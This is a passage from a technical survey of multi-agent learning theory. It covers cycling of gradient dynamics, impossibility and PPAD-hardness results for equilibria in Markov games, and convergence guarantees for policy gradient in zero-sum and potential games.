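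$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4\\ -4 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the matrix is symmetric everywhere, the field is the gradient of one function, and the game is a potential game. If it is antisymmetric everywhere, the game conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and play can rotate. Most games combine the two. Splitting the matrix does not generally split the game into one game of each kind, but *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows how to split finite games this way.

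Rotation also slows learning in games that do settle. Suppose each player in matching pennies receives a small penalty for leaning away from even odds, $0.2x^2$ for row and $0.2y^2$ for column. In continuous time, play now spirals inwards. In discrete time, each step of size $h$ multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-0.4h)^2 + 16h^2$, which is below 1 only if $h$ is less than about 0.05. Without the rotation, play would converge for any step size below 5. The players also lack a measure of progress, because the row player's payoff $4xy$ rises and falls as play goes round, even when both strategies are getting worse.

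A learner can still reach an equilibrium if the field around the equilibrium points inwards. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* that policy gradient then converges with high probability if it starts close enough. In matching pennies, the field points exactly sideways. The problem extends to other games whose equilibria require players to randomise. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) cite proofs in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that, in almost all games with a payoff table, a large family of learning rules, including a form of gradient descent, is not drawn to such equilibria. This matters for StarCraft because a player with a predictable strategy is easy to counter.

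### When the average of play converges

The average over training can be close to equilibrium even when the players are far from it. The column player's update changes $y$ by $-4hx$ at each step, so the changes over $T$ steps add up to $-4h$ times the sum of all the $x$ values. The average of $x$ is therefore

$$\bar x = \frac{y_{\text{start}} - y_{\text{end}}}{4hT}.$$

The numerator can never exceed 1, so the average approaches zero as $T$ grows, as long as neither probability hits a limit. After the 82 steps above, the row player's average probability of heads is 48.6%, although its current probability is 6%. An opponent who knew the current strategy could win an average of 0.89 a round, but one who knew the averaged strategy could win only 0.03.

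Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved a more general result for two players with two actions each. If both follow their exact gradients with infinitesimal steps, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for finite steps that shrink over time.

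Fixed step sizes push play to the edge of the strategy space, where the simple formula for the average no longer applies. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed a version of gradient descent in which each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and sets its probabilities from these totals. In two-action zero-sum games like matching pennies, after some point at least one player is always using a pure strategy. The totals spiral outwards by a roughly constant amount per turn, and each turn of the spiral takes time proportional to the distance already covered, so $k$ turns take about $k^2$ rounds. Each turn adds a bounded amount of regret, so total regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The average strategies still converge to the exact equilibrium, because in a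 two-player zero-sum game they are close to equilibrium when both players have low regret per round.

For larger zero-sum games with fixed steps, the older guarantee is that the players' average strategies get close to equilibrium, with an error proportional to the step size. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the stronger result, that the averages converge to equilibrium, to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of strategies, if the players learn symmetrically with large enough steps.

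These results are little help with neural networks, because averaging weights doesn't average behaviour. For example, a network with two weights might play heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w_1w_2})$. The weights $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give heads 98% of the time, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives heads 50% of the time.

An engineer could instead store many past networks and draw one at random before each game, which reproduces average play. But average play is close to equilibrium only if the learners had low regret. Gradient steps ensure low regret when a player's payoff is a linear or concave function of its own parameters, as in matching pennies, but the payoff is generally neither when the player is a neural network. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) warn that averaging may fail altogether in that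 case. They obtain a guarantee for zero-sum Markov games by making one player learn much more slowly than the other.

In matching pennies, the last iterate gets worse as training goes on. AlphaStar's pure self-play agent typically lost to at least one of its predecessors, which cycling would explain.

### Cycling in simple control problems

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with a payoff table. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found a worse failure in a standard problem from engineering, where each player has its own goal and the interests are only partly opposed. Several controllers act on one system, as several motors might drive one machine. The state $z$ is a list of numbers that changes by a linear rule,

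$$z(t+1) = A\,z(t) + \sum_i B_i\,u_i(t),$$

where $u_i$ is the control that player $i$ applies. Each policy is linear too, $u_i = -K_i z$, and the entries of the matrix $K_i$ are the parameters that player $i$ learns. Each player wants to minimise its own quadratic cost,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} z(t)^\top Q_i\, z(t) + u_i(t)^\top R_i\, u_i(t)\right],$$

in which $Q_i$ sets how much player $i$ minds each part of the state being away from zero and $R_i$ sets the price of control.

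Poor local optima can't be why gradient learning fails to settle. If the other players keep their policies fixed, each player faces a single-agent problem in which a zero gradient means the policy is optimal. Mazumdar and colleagues use this to prove that, if the starting states vary enough, every point where all the players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, so policy gradient can only settle at an equilibrium.

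Gradient learning may never settle, because an equilibrium guarantees only that no player can do better by changing its choice alone. In a simple game, two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ to minimize their respective losses, $\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2+2xy$. The point $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium, because if either player chooses 0, the other's best choice is also 0. But if the players are at $(0.1,-0.1)$, the first player's gradient is $0.1-0.2=-0.1$, so it lowers its loss by raising $x$. The second player likewise lowers its loss by making $y$ more negative. A gradient step of size 0.05 moves them to $(0.105,-0.105)$, further from the equilibrium.

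Whether gradient learning settles at an equilibrium generally depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the cost gradients there. One gradient step of size $h$ multiplies a small departure along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-h\lambda$, so with small steps the departure shrinks if $\lambda$ is positive and grows if it is negative. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if some eigenvalues have positive real parts and the rest have negative ones, players who start at random near the equilibrium have zero probability of converging to it.

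In one of their games, the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, $-0.21$ and $-0.06$. With their step size of 0.05, a deviation along the eigenvector for $-0.21$ grows by about 1% per step and doubles in about 66 steps.

One experiment measured how often policy gradient would avoid a game's equilibrium, using random games with two players and two state variables, so that each player had only two parameters to learn. It fixed the first player's costs, tried various settings for the second player, and drew 1,000 random matrices $A$ for each setting. Policy gradient would avoid the equilibrium in 0% to about 25% of the games, depending on the setting. At the worst setting, the first player cared 100 times more about the second state variable than the first, and the second player had the opposite priorities. The 25% rate therefore comes from one family of games with sharply conflicting goals and isn't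 an estimate for control problems or games in general.

The researchers then ran policy gradient on two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and settled into a repeating loop, called a limit cycle. Different starting points led to the same loop, whereas in continuous-time matching pennies each starting distance has its own circle. Neither the average parameters nor the average payoffs converged to their equilibrium values. A theorem shows that the players avoid the equilibrium even with arbitrarily small steps, but the loops were observed in simulations rather than proved.

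Hidden information, noise and neural networks can't explain the failure to settle in these problems, because the players see the whole state, know their exact gradients and have only four parameters between them. Policy gradient provably finds the best policy with one controller, but adding a second learner with a partly different goal removes that guarantee. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves that suitable gradient methods still succeed when two controllers have exactly opposed goals.

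Mazumdar and colleagues expect the same trouble in more complex games. They argue that actor-critic methods and estimated gradients won't avoid it, because on average they follow the same vector field. Their expectation about complex games is a conjecture, since added complexity can also help. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) cites a proof that natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, reaches the Nash equilibrium when the game has a finite length and random disturbances affect the state. It adds that the general behaviour of policy gradient in these games is not fully understood.

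Penalising players for moving away from a reference policy can also stop the cycling. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, add such a penalty with weight $\rho$ to each player's cost in linear-quadratic games. They prove that learning converges locally if $\rho$ is large enough and the reference policy keeps the system stable, even if that policy is not an equilibrium. However, play then settles at a point shifted towards the reference policy. In their example, $\rho=0.001$ was enough to stop the cycling and left the players close to the true equilibrium. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from its imitation policy has a similar form but a different purpose.

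### Two impossibility theorems

These repairs leave open whether some better learning rule could reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Such a rule is easy to write down if it may use everyone's payoffs, because it can compute an equilibrium and move straight towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's change of strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Independent policy gradient with exact gradients is uncoupled.

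One of their proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. If player 3's payoff rises from 1 to 1.083 for one of the two ways it can differ from player 1, then player 1 must choose its first action 52% of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, although player 1's own payoffs have not changed. The equilibrium probabilities of each player's first action move from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.52, 0.5, 0.5)$.

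A rule that converges in the changed game must leave player 1 at rest at $(0.52, 0.5, 0.5)$. Player 1 can't tell the two games apart, so it must also stay at rest there in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for every value near 0.5, so a change in player 1's own strategy near the equilibrium has no effect on its motion, and the Jacobian's diagonal entry for player 1 is zero. By symmetry, all three diagonal entries are zero. Their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues also sum to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, which a stable resting point requires. So no uncoupled rule can be stable at this equilibrium and also converge in all the neighbouring games.

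The theorem shows that no single smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that depends only on current strategies can converge to a stable equilibrium in every game, even among games with just one equilibrium. This holds for any set of games that includes all those with payoffs close to the example's, so slightly changing the payoffs doesn't help.

The theorem does not rule out success in special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell name two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games as exceptions, because a player's own payoffs there reveal a good deal about the other player's. In a team with a shared reward, they reveal everything. The theorem therefore doesn't count against learning in SMAC, or in StarCraft II and Dota 2 if each side acts as one player. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two economists, shows that randomness and memory also get around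 the theorem. Uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which no one randomises, if one exists. They find it by searching, and the result doesn't guarantee that the search is fast.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that players know only their own payoffs. Its theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule that maps the current strategies to the next ones and never moves players away from a Nash equilibrium. For one game with two players and three actions each, no such rule converges to the set of equilibria, in a sense the paper defines.

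The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of strategies. No rule can carry all strategies steadily into a thin band around this loop. Such a rule would continuously deform the whole space, which has no hole, into a band that has one, and this is topologically impossible.

Here "converges" means that some quantity falls steadily whenever play is away from equilibrium and stays constant along the loop. This is stricter than requiring every path to end at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues discuss a learning rule that always brings play to the loop but does not meet the stricter condition. Under that rule, tiny disturbances could push play off the loop at one point, let it return at another, and then nudge it along the loop to where it began. Their theorem rules out convergence in the strict sense, but it does not rule out a rule whose undisturbed paths all reach equilibria.

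The result complements the 2003 theorem but isn't strictly stronger, because it depends on a special game. Most games have separate, isolated equilibria, and for those Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge. That rule moves straight toward an equilibrium chosen and computed in advance, and no efficient algorithm for computing one is known. A second version of the theorem covers approximate equilibria and a set of games with positive probability, but it also assumes that the rule doesn't move at any approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues calculated in 2022 that this version allows a tolerance of up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover rules with random steps. Even jumping to random strategies eventually lands near an equilibrium, though it can take exponentially long.

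Both theorems are worst-case results. They show that every rule of a certain kind fails in at least one game, but not how common such games are or how badly a learner would play in them. Learning can also fail to settle in games that weren't specially constructed. Milionis and colleagues cite studies in which many learning rules behaved chaotically across wide classes of games.

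## Could an efficient algorithm find an equilibrium in every game?

Players who could compute an equilibrium in advance would not need to reach one by learning, but the computation takes time. Complexity theory studies how fast the running time of any algorithm must grow with the size of the game, so its limits apply to policy gradient, league training and methods not yet invented. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game's description.

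### Searches that are bound to succeed

John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. The complexity class PPAD contains search problems of this kind, where a solution always exists and the challenge is to find it.

PPAD consists of the search problems that can be efficiently translated into a standard one, set in a maze of numbered rooms joined by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor in and at most one out, and a short program computes both from the room's number. Room 0 has a corridor out but none in. A walker who starts there can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need one more corridor in than it has, so the walk must end in a room with no way out. The task is to find any room other than room 0 where a path starts or ends. If the room numbers have 100 binary digits, there are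 about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rooms, and a computer that visits a billion a second could need 40 trillion years.

A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved this. A proof would also show that P differs from NP.

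Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in one-shot games with two players. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) credits this result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and to Chen, Deng and Teng. Zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them efficiently. In other games, the hard part is working out which actions each player uses. Once those are known, linear equations and inequalities yield the probabilities. But if each player has 50 actions, there are about $10^{30}$ pairs of sets to consider. Finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-hard when the permitted error shrinks like any fixed power of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions.

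### Why coarse correlated equilibria are easy in one-shot games

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because it can correlate the players' actions. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and each player's conditions are linear in them. Two players with ten actions each give 100 unknowns and 20 conditions, one for each fixed action a player might switch to. A linear program solves this quickly. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so each joint probability must be a product of two unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear.

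The players' average play also converges to a CCE without central computation if each player keeps its regret low.

The same relaxation does not work for stationary policies in Markov games. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that computing even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed error tolerance. This result applies when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If it must hold only on average over starting states, they proved hardness for a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows, or for a fixed tolerance under a further conjecture.

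### How time and state bring the difficulty back

The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state. Correlation has no effect in these games because no other player acts at the same time and a stationary policy makes a fresh random choice at every visit to a state. Every stationary CCE of such a game therefore amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

Turn-based games that have a last step are easy to solve by backward induction. The player who moves last picks the best action, the player before takes that into account, and so on back to the start. This needs no randomness. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show that finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard when the game goes on forever and the policies must be stationary.

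A 2006 example by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman shows what goes wrong. The game has two states and a discount factor of 0.75. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can keep the game in its current state or send it to the other.

| Move | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
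| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send, because sending is worth 9 and keeping is worth 4. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep. Player 2 should send if player 1 sends (5.1 compared with 4) and keep if player 1 keeps. Player 2 therefore wants to match player 1's choice, while player 1 wants to avoid a match, as in matching pennies, although they never act at the same time. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

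Backward induction on the same game gives these moves:

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | keep | send | send | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| Player 2 | keep | keep | send | send | keep | keep | keep | send |

The moves never settle, no matter how many steps we add. If they did, the final pair would be a stationary equilibrium without randomness, and this game has none.

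Two probabilities are easy to find by hand, but the hard games link many states in loops, so the right probability in one state depends on the probabilities in others. Daskalakis and Golowich's team built groups of states that behave like the gates of a circuit. The probability of an action represents the value on a wire, and the rewards make it unprofitable for a player to choose a probability that violates the gate's rule. Any equilibrium therefore gives consistent values for a circuit whose wires form loops, and finding such values is PPAD-complete.

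This proof left open whether correlation helps in games where it does have an effect. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. In these games, a CCE need not amount to a Nash equilibrium, but finding a stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. Finding an equilibrium becomes easy if the players can draw one shared random number at the start and use it to choose the stationary policies they follow for the whole game.

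Policies that depend on the time as well as the state also remove the difficulty. Backward induction then works again, computing a one-shot CCE for every state at every step. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such a policy in an unknown game in polynomial time. It can still be impractical, because their bound on the number of games needed includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$, which is $10^{20}$ for a discount factor of 0.99.

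### Independent learners cannot guarantee low regret

That learning algorithm relies on random numbers shared among the players. Fully independent learners have none, and in one-shot games they don't need any. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that Markov games are different. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm guarantees every player low regret in every two-player Markov game when players use policies that depend on state and time. This holds even for games with a known last step, where computing a CCE is easy.

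The proof uses the fact that if independent learners play $T$ episodes with low regret, a random choice among their $T$ joint policies is an approximate CCE. This kind of equilibrium is called sparse because it mixes a limited number of joint policies, and the players act independently within each one. Foster and colleagues show that finding a sparse CCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a centralized algorithm with a full description of the game.

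Suppose two players repeat a hard one-shot game many times, seeing each other's past moves, and a list of $T$ joint policies forms a CCE. A deviating player does not know which entry is in use, but can infer it from the opponent's early moves and exploit it for the rest of the episode. About 20 informative yes-or-no observations are enough to identify one entry among a million. In a CCE no deviation gains much, so at least one entry must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in some round. A computer can check every entry and round quickly, so an efficient algorithm for finding the list would also solve the one-shot game.

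If the policies on the list can depend on history, they can punish a deviating player, and this argument fails. For that case, Foster and colleagues add a third player who earns whatever one of the others could gain by switching actions, and whose earnings the others cannot push below zero. The theorem then holds for three players under a slightly stronger assumption, but the two-player case remains open. They also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that the number of observations needed in unknown games can grow exponentially with the number of players.

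In the theorem, deviations include policies that use memory, which can earn more than policies without memory even in a tiny game. Suppose the opponent picks one of two actions at random and then repeats it. A player earns 1/2 if the opponent's first action is action 1, and another 1/2 for matching the opponent's second action. A policy without memory earns 1/2 on average. A policy that infers the opponent's first action from its own first reward can always match the second, so it earns 3/4 on average. Efficient independent algorithms do exist if deviations are limited to policies without memory.

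### The 2026 bounds for discounted games

In September 2026, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar extended the hardness result to discounted games and gave an algorithm that comes fairly close to the limit (*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*).

Their lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which is stronger than the usual assumption. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the maze problem grows exponentially with the size of the maze's description. The hypothesis is known to imply that finding a Nash equilibrium of an $n$-by-$n$ game, within a certain fixed tolerance, takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is called quasi-polynomial time. For $n=1{,}000$, with logarithms to base 2, this is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$.

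Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficiently accurate sparse CCE in every discounted game. The result allows the number of policies in the mixture to be any fixed power of the game's size $N$, and it applies when the error must be below $1/N^K$, where $K$ depends on that power and on the discount factor. The proof again repeats a hard one-shot game, this time for a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. Discounting multiplies the rewards in the last rounds by a power of $1/n$, so only a very small error guarantees good play in those rounds.

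In their algorithm, each player adjusts its action probabilities separately for every state and step, using its own estimates of the action values. The players share no random numbers and don't communicate. The main difficulty is that changing early moves alters which later states come up, so the algorithm uses smaller learning steps for early moves than for late ones. In a game of $H$ steps, regret per episode falls in proportion to $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes. With $H=10$, halving this regret takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

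For discounted games, the algorithm ignores all steps after the remaining rewards become negligible. The number of steps it considers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for a fixed discount factor. For an error of 1% of the largest possible total reward, the algorithm has to consider 8 steps if the discount factor is 0.5, and 528 if it is 0.99. In the second case, the number of episodes grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{528}$. If the players see only their own play, the guarantee also requires that every state come up often enough.

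The paper's theorem covers only sparse equilibria, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for other kinds. Its conclusion makes the broader claim that no polynomial-time algorithm computes a CCE in these games.

### How V-learning escapes

One of them is V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues analysed in *V-Learning* (2021) for games with a fixed number of steps, $H$. Each player keeps one value for each state and step, and chooses actions there with a low-regret algorithm that needs only that player's own rewards. V-learning needs on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. With ten players and ten actions each, $A$ is 10, whereas the number of joint actions is 10 billion.

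The players learn independently, but they need shared random numbers to play the joint policy they learned. They first draw a past training episode together. At each state, they then draw an earlier visit to that state, switch to the episode in which it happened, and act with the policies they held then. The resulting joint policy is correlated and depends on the history of the current game.

This avoids the hardness proof because the mixture is so large. After 1,000 training episodes in a game with 10 states and 10 steps, it can contain up to $10^{300{,}003}$ joint policies. A deviating player would need about a million informative yes-or-no observations to identify the one in use, but the game lasts only ten steps.

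Practitioners rarely deploy such policies. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, object that the policies' complexity grows with the length of the game and that practical systems typically use stationary policies. They avoid the hardness by changing the definition of equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that players need shared randomness whenever they use the policy, which is also true of the CCE policies that depend only on state and time. Two opponents in StarCraft II have no reason to share random numbers. Dependence on history is less of an obstacle in itself, because many game-playing networks have memory, although they use it to keep track of what they have seen rather than to replay their training.

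### Why a shared reward doesn't make teams easy

Teammates have no conflict of interest, so if they all see the full state, a central planner can treat the team as a single agent and efficiently find the best joint policy, much as a single controller did in the climbing game.

But agents in a Dec-POMDP have private observations, and Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that finding the best joint policy in one with a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time; here, the question is whether some joint policy reaches a given return. The hardest problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the ones about PPAD, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

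Just writing down a policy can take exponential space. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that plays for ten steps has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{308}$. The planner also can't work through the game state by state, because an agent's best action depends on what its teammates may have seen and how they would respond to it. If the agents could freely share all their observations, the team would again be a single agent, and the problem would be easier, though still hard.

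Competition between teams has the same problem. A team whose members see different things is like a single player who forgets what it knew. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* cites a 1992 proof that even deciding whether such a player can secure a given payoff is NP-hard.

### What the hardness results leave open

All these theorems concern the worst games in a class, and special structure can make a game much easier to solve. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford found an efficient algorithm for turn-based games in which each player receives rewards in only one state, which it controls, and those rewards always have the same sign. SMAC battles may also be far from the worst case for teams, because the agents rarely need information that only a teammate has.

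The PPAD results don't apply to StarCraft II if we treat it as a zero-sum game between two players. V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium in such games in polynomial time, provided that the players see the full state. But this doesn't explain AlphaStar's success, because with $H = 1{,}000$ steps and $A = 10^{26}$ actions, the term $H^5A$ in the bound is $10^{41}$, before we count the states or allow for hidden information.

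Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of the game, but StarCraft II has a fixed size. It may be far from the worst case, but nobody has identified a property of the game that would prove this. The hardness results also concern finding equilibria, and an agent can beat professionals without being near one. OpenAI Five was far from an equilibrium when it beat the world champions, so its victory is not evidence that training solved a hard equilibrium problem.

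## In which games is policy gradient proved to converge?

The hardness results concern the worst games in a class, so they don't rule out convergence theorems for games with more structure. Policy gradient has been proved to converge in two-player zero-sum Markov games and in Markov potential games, which include team games in which every player sees the full state. For other games, the known theorems require either that learning starts near a suitable equilibrium or that players optimize something other than their expected reward.

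### When a zero gradient means a best response

Most of the proofs rely on a property called gradient domination. Suppose agent $i$ stores its policy as a table of action probabilities and everyone else's policy stays fixed. Then for every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \;\le\; C\,\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,\big\langle \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi),\; \bar\pi_i-\pi_i\big\rangle .$$

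The left side is what the agent would gain by switching to $\pi_i'$. The right side is a constant times the largest improvement the gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts no improvement, no other policy does better, so the agent is already playing a best response.

With a tabular policy, a zero gradient guarantees a best response. If a better policy exists, it must take an action with a positive advantage in some state. The agent can raise that action's probability without changing its behaviour in other states, so the gradient is not zero. With a neural network, the weight change that raises this probability may make the policy worse in other states, so the guarantee no longer holds.

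The constant $C$ compares how often a best response visits each state with how often games start there. If the best response spends most of its time in a state where only one game in a million starts, $C$ is about a million. The gradient can then be tiny even when a player could gain a lot by changing policy.

Several learners can cycle even when gradient domination holds. It holds in matching pennies, for example, where two players following exact gradients circle the equilibrium forever. For each class of games, a convergence proof must therefore also show that the players approach a point where all their gradients vanish.

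### Zero-sum games with a slow and a fast player

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved that policy gradient converges in two-player zero-sum Markov games. In their setting, both players use REINFORCE and see the state and their own actions and rewards, but not the opponent's actions. Each player takes a small share of its actions at random to limit the noise in its gradient estimates, and one player learns much more slowly than the other.

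Matching pennies shows why the difference in speed helps. Let $x$ again be the amount by which the row player's probability of heads exceeds one half. If the column player always has time to find its best response, the row player's expected payoff is $-2|x|$. This payoff has a single maximum, at even odds, which the row player can approach by following the gradient. With a step size of 0.001, it moves by 0.002 at a time and ends up within 0.002 of the equilibrium. The column player keeps switching between always heads and always tails, so an opponent who knew its current choice would win every round.

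The theorem is accordingly one-sided. Let $V(x,y)$ be the expected reward of the fast player, which the slow player wants to minimise, and let $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ be the slow player's policies during training. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max_{y}V\big(x^{(k)},y\big)\right]-\min_x\max_y V(x,y)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

after a number of games that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, and the constant from gradient domination. The formula averages the errors of the slow player's policies and does not average the policies themselves. A policy drawn at random from the slow player's training history is therefore close to equilibrium in expectation. The last one might not be, and the theorem promises nothing about any of the fast player's policies. To cover both sides, the players can train again with their roles reversed.

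The proof requires step sizes of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\varepsilon^{6}$ for the fast one. Ignoring constants, these are about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents. The players must also agree in advance on who is slow, so they are not quite independent.

### Guarantees for the final policy in zero-sum games

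Two players with equal step sizes can also converge if they anticipate each other's moves. In the extragradient method, both take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. For matching pennies with step size $h$, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

$$(1-16h^2)^2+16h^2 = 1-16h^2+256h^4 .$$

With $h=0.05$, the squared distance falls by 3.8% per step, whereas plain gradient steps increased it by 4%. The distance takes 118 steps to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Optimistic gradient methods have a similar effect without the trial step, because they use the change since the previous gradient as a forecast. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces the two ideas to papers from 1976 and 1980, and notes that both methods have last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games,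 which many standard methods lack.

Extending this to Markov games was difficult because a player's expected reward is no longer a linear function of its action probabilities. The standard proof requires the players' combined gradient to point at least partly towards an equilibrium from every point. Daskalakis and colleagues found that this condition fails even in a game with one state and two actions per player, although the extragradient method still converged in their simulations.

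Later methods avoided the problem by learning policies and state values separately. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the fastest known guarantee of this kind. Two players learn from one continuous run of play, and each sees only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. They measure future rewards with a shared estimate $w$ of each state's value, which both can compute from what they see. With $w$ fixed, every state becomes a small one-shot game, and the players learn to play it with a regularised policy update. They change $w$ only after visiting every state at least once, and only by a small amount, so that the policies can keep up with the changes in the one-shot games.

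The regulariser is a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. A player who sees only the results of its own actions must multiply the result of an action with probability 0.001 by 1,000 to get an unbiased estimate, which makes the estimates for rare actions very noisy. The barrier keeps probabilities from getting too small too early, and the algorithm weakens it as the value estimates improve.

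Zhang measures error by the gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. With high probability, at every time $t$ the gap of the current policies is at most of order

$$\frac{A+B}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)(t+1)}\right)^{1/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, and $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever policies the players use. Halving the error takes 16 times as much play. The best earlier result that covered every moment of training, from 2023, needed more than 500 times as much. Zhang used GPT-6 Astra to help with calculations in the proofs and to check them.

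The exponent is probably the best possible for such learners. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ on the root-mean-square error, even in games with a single state. Average policies can converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much play for the final policy but 4 times as much for the average policy.

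*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) studies the same question for games with more than two players, who interact in pairs on a network.

### What regularised learning converges to

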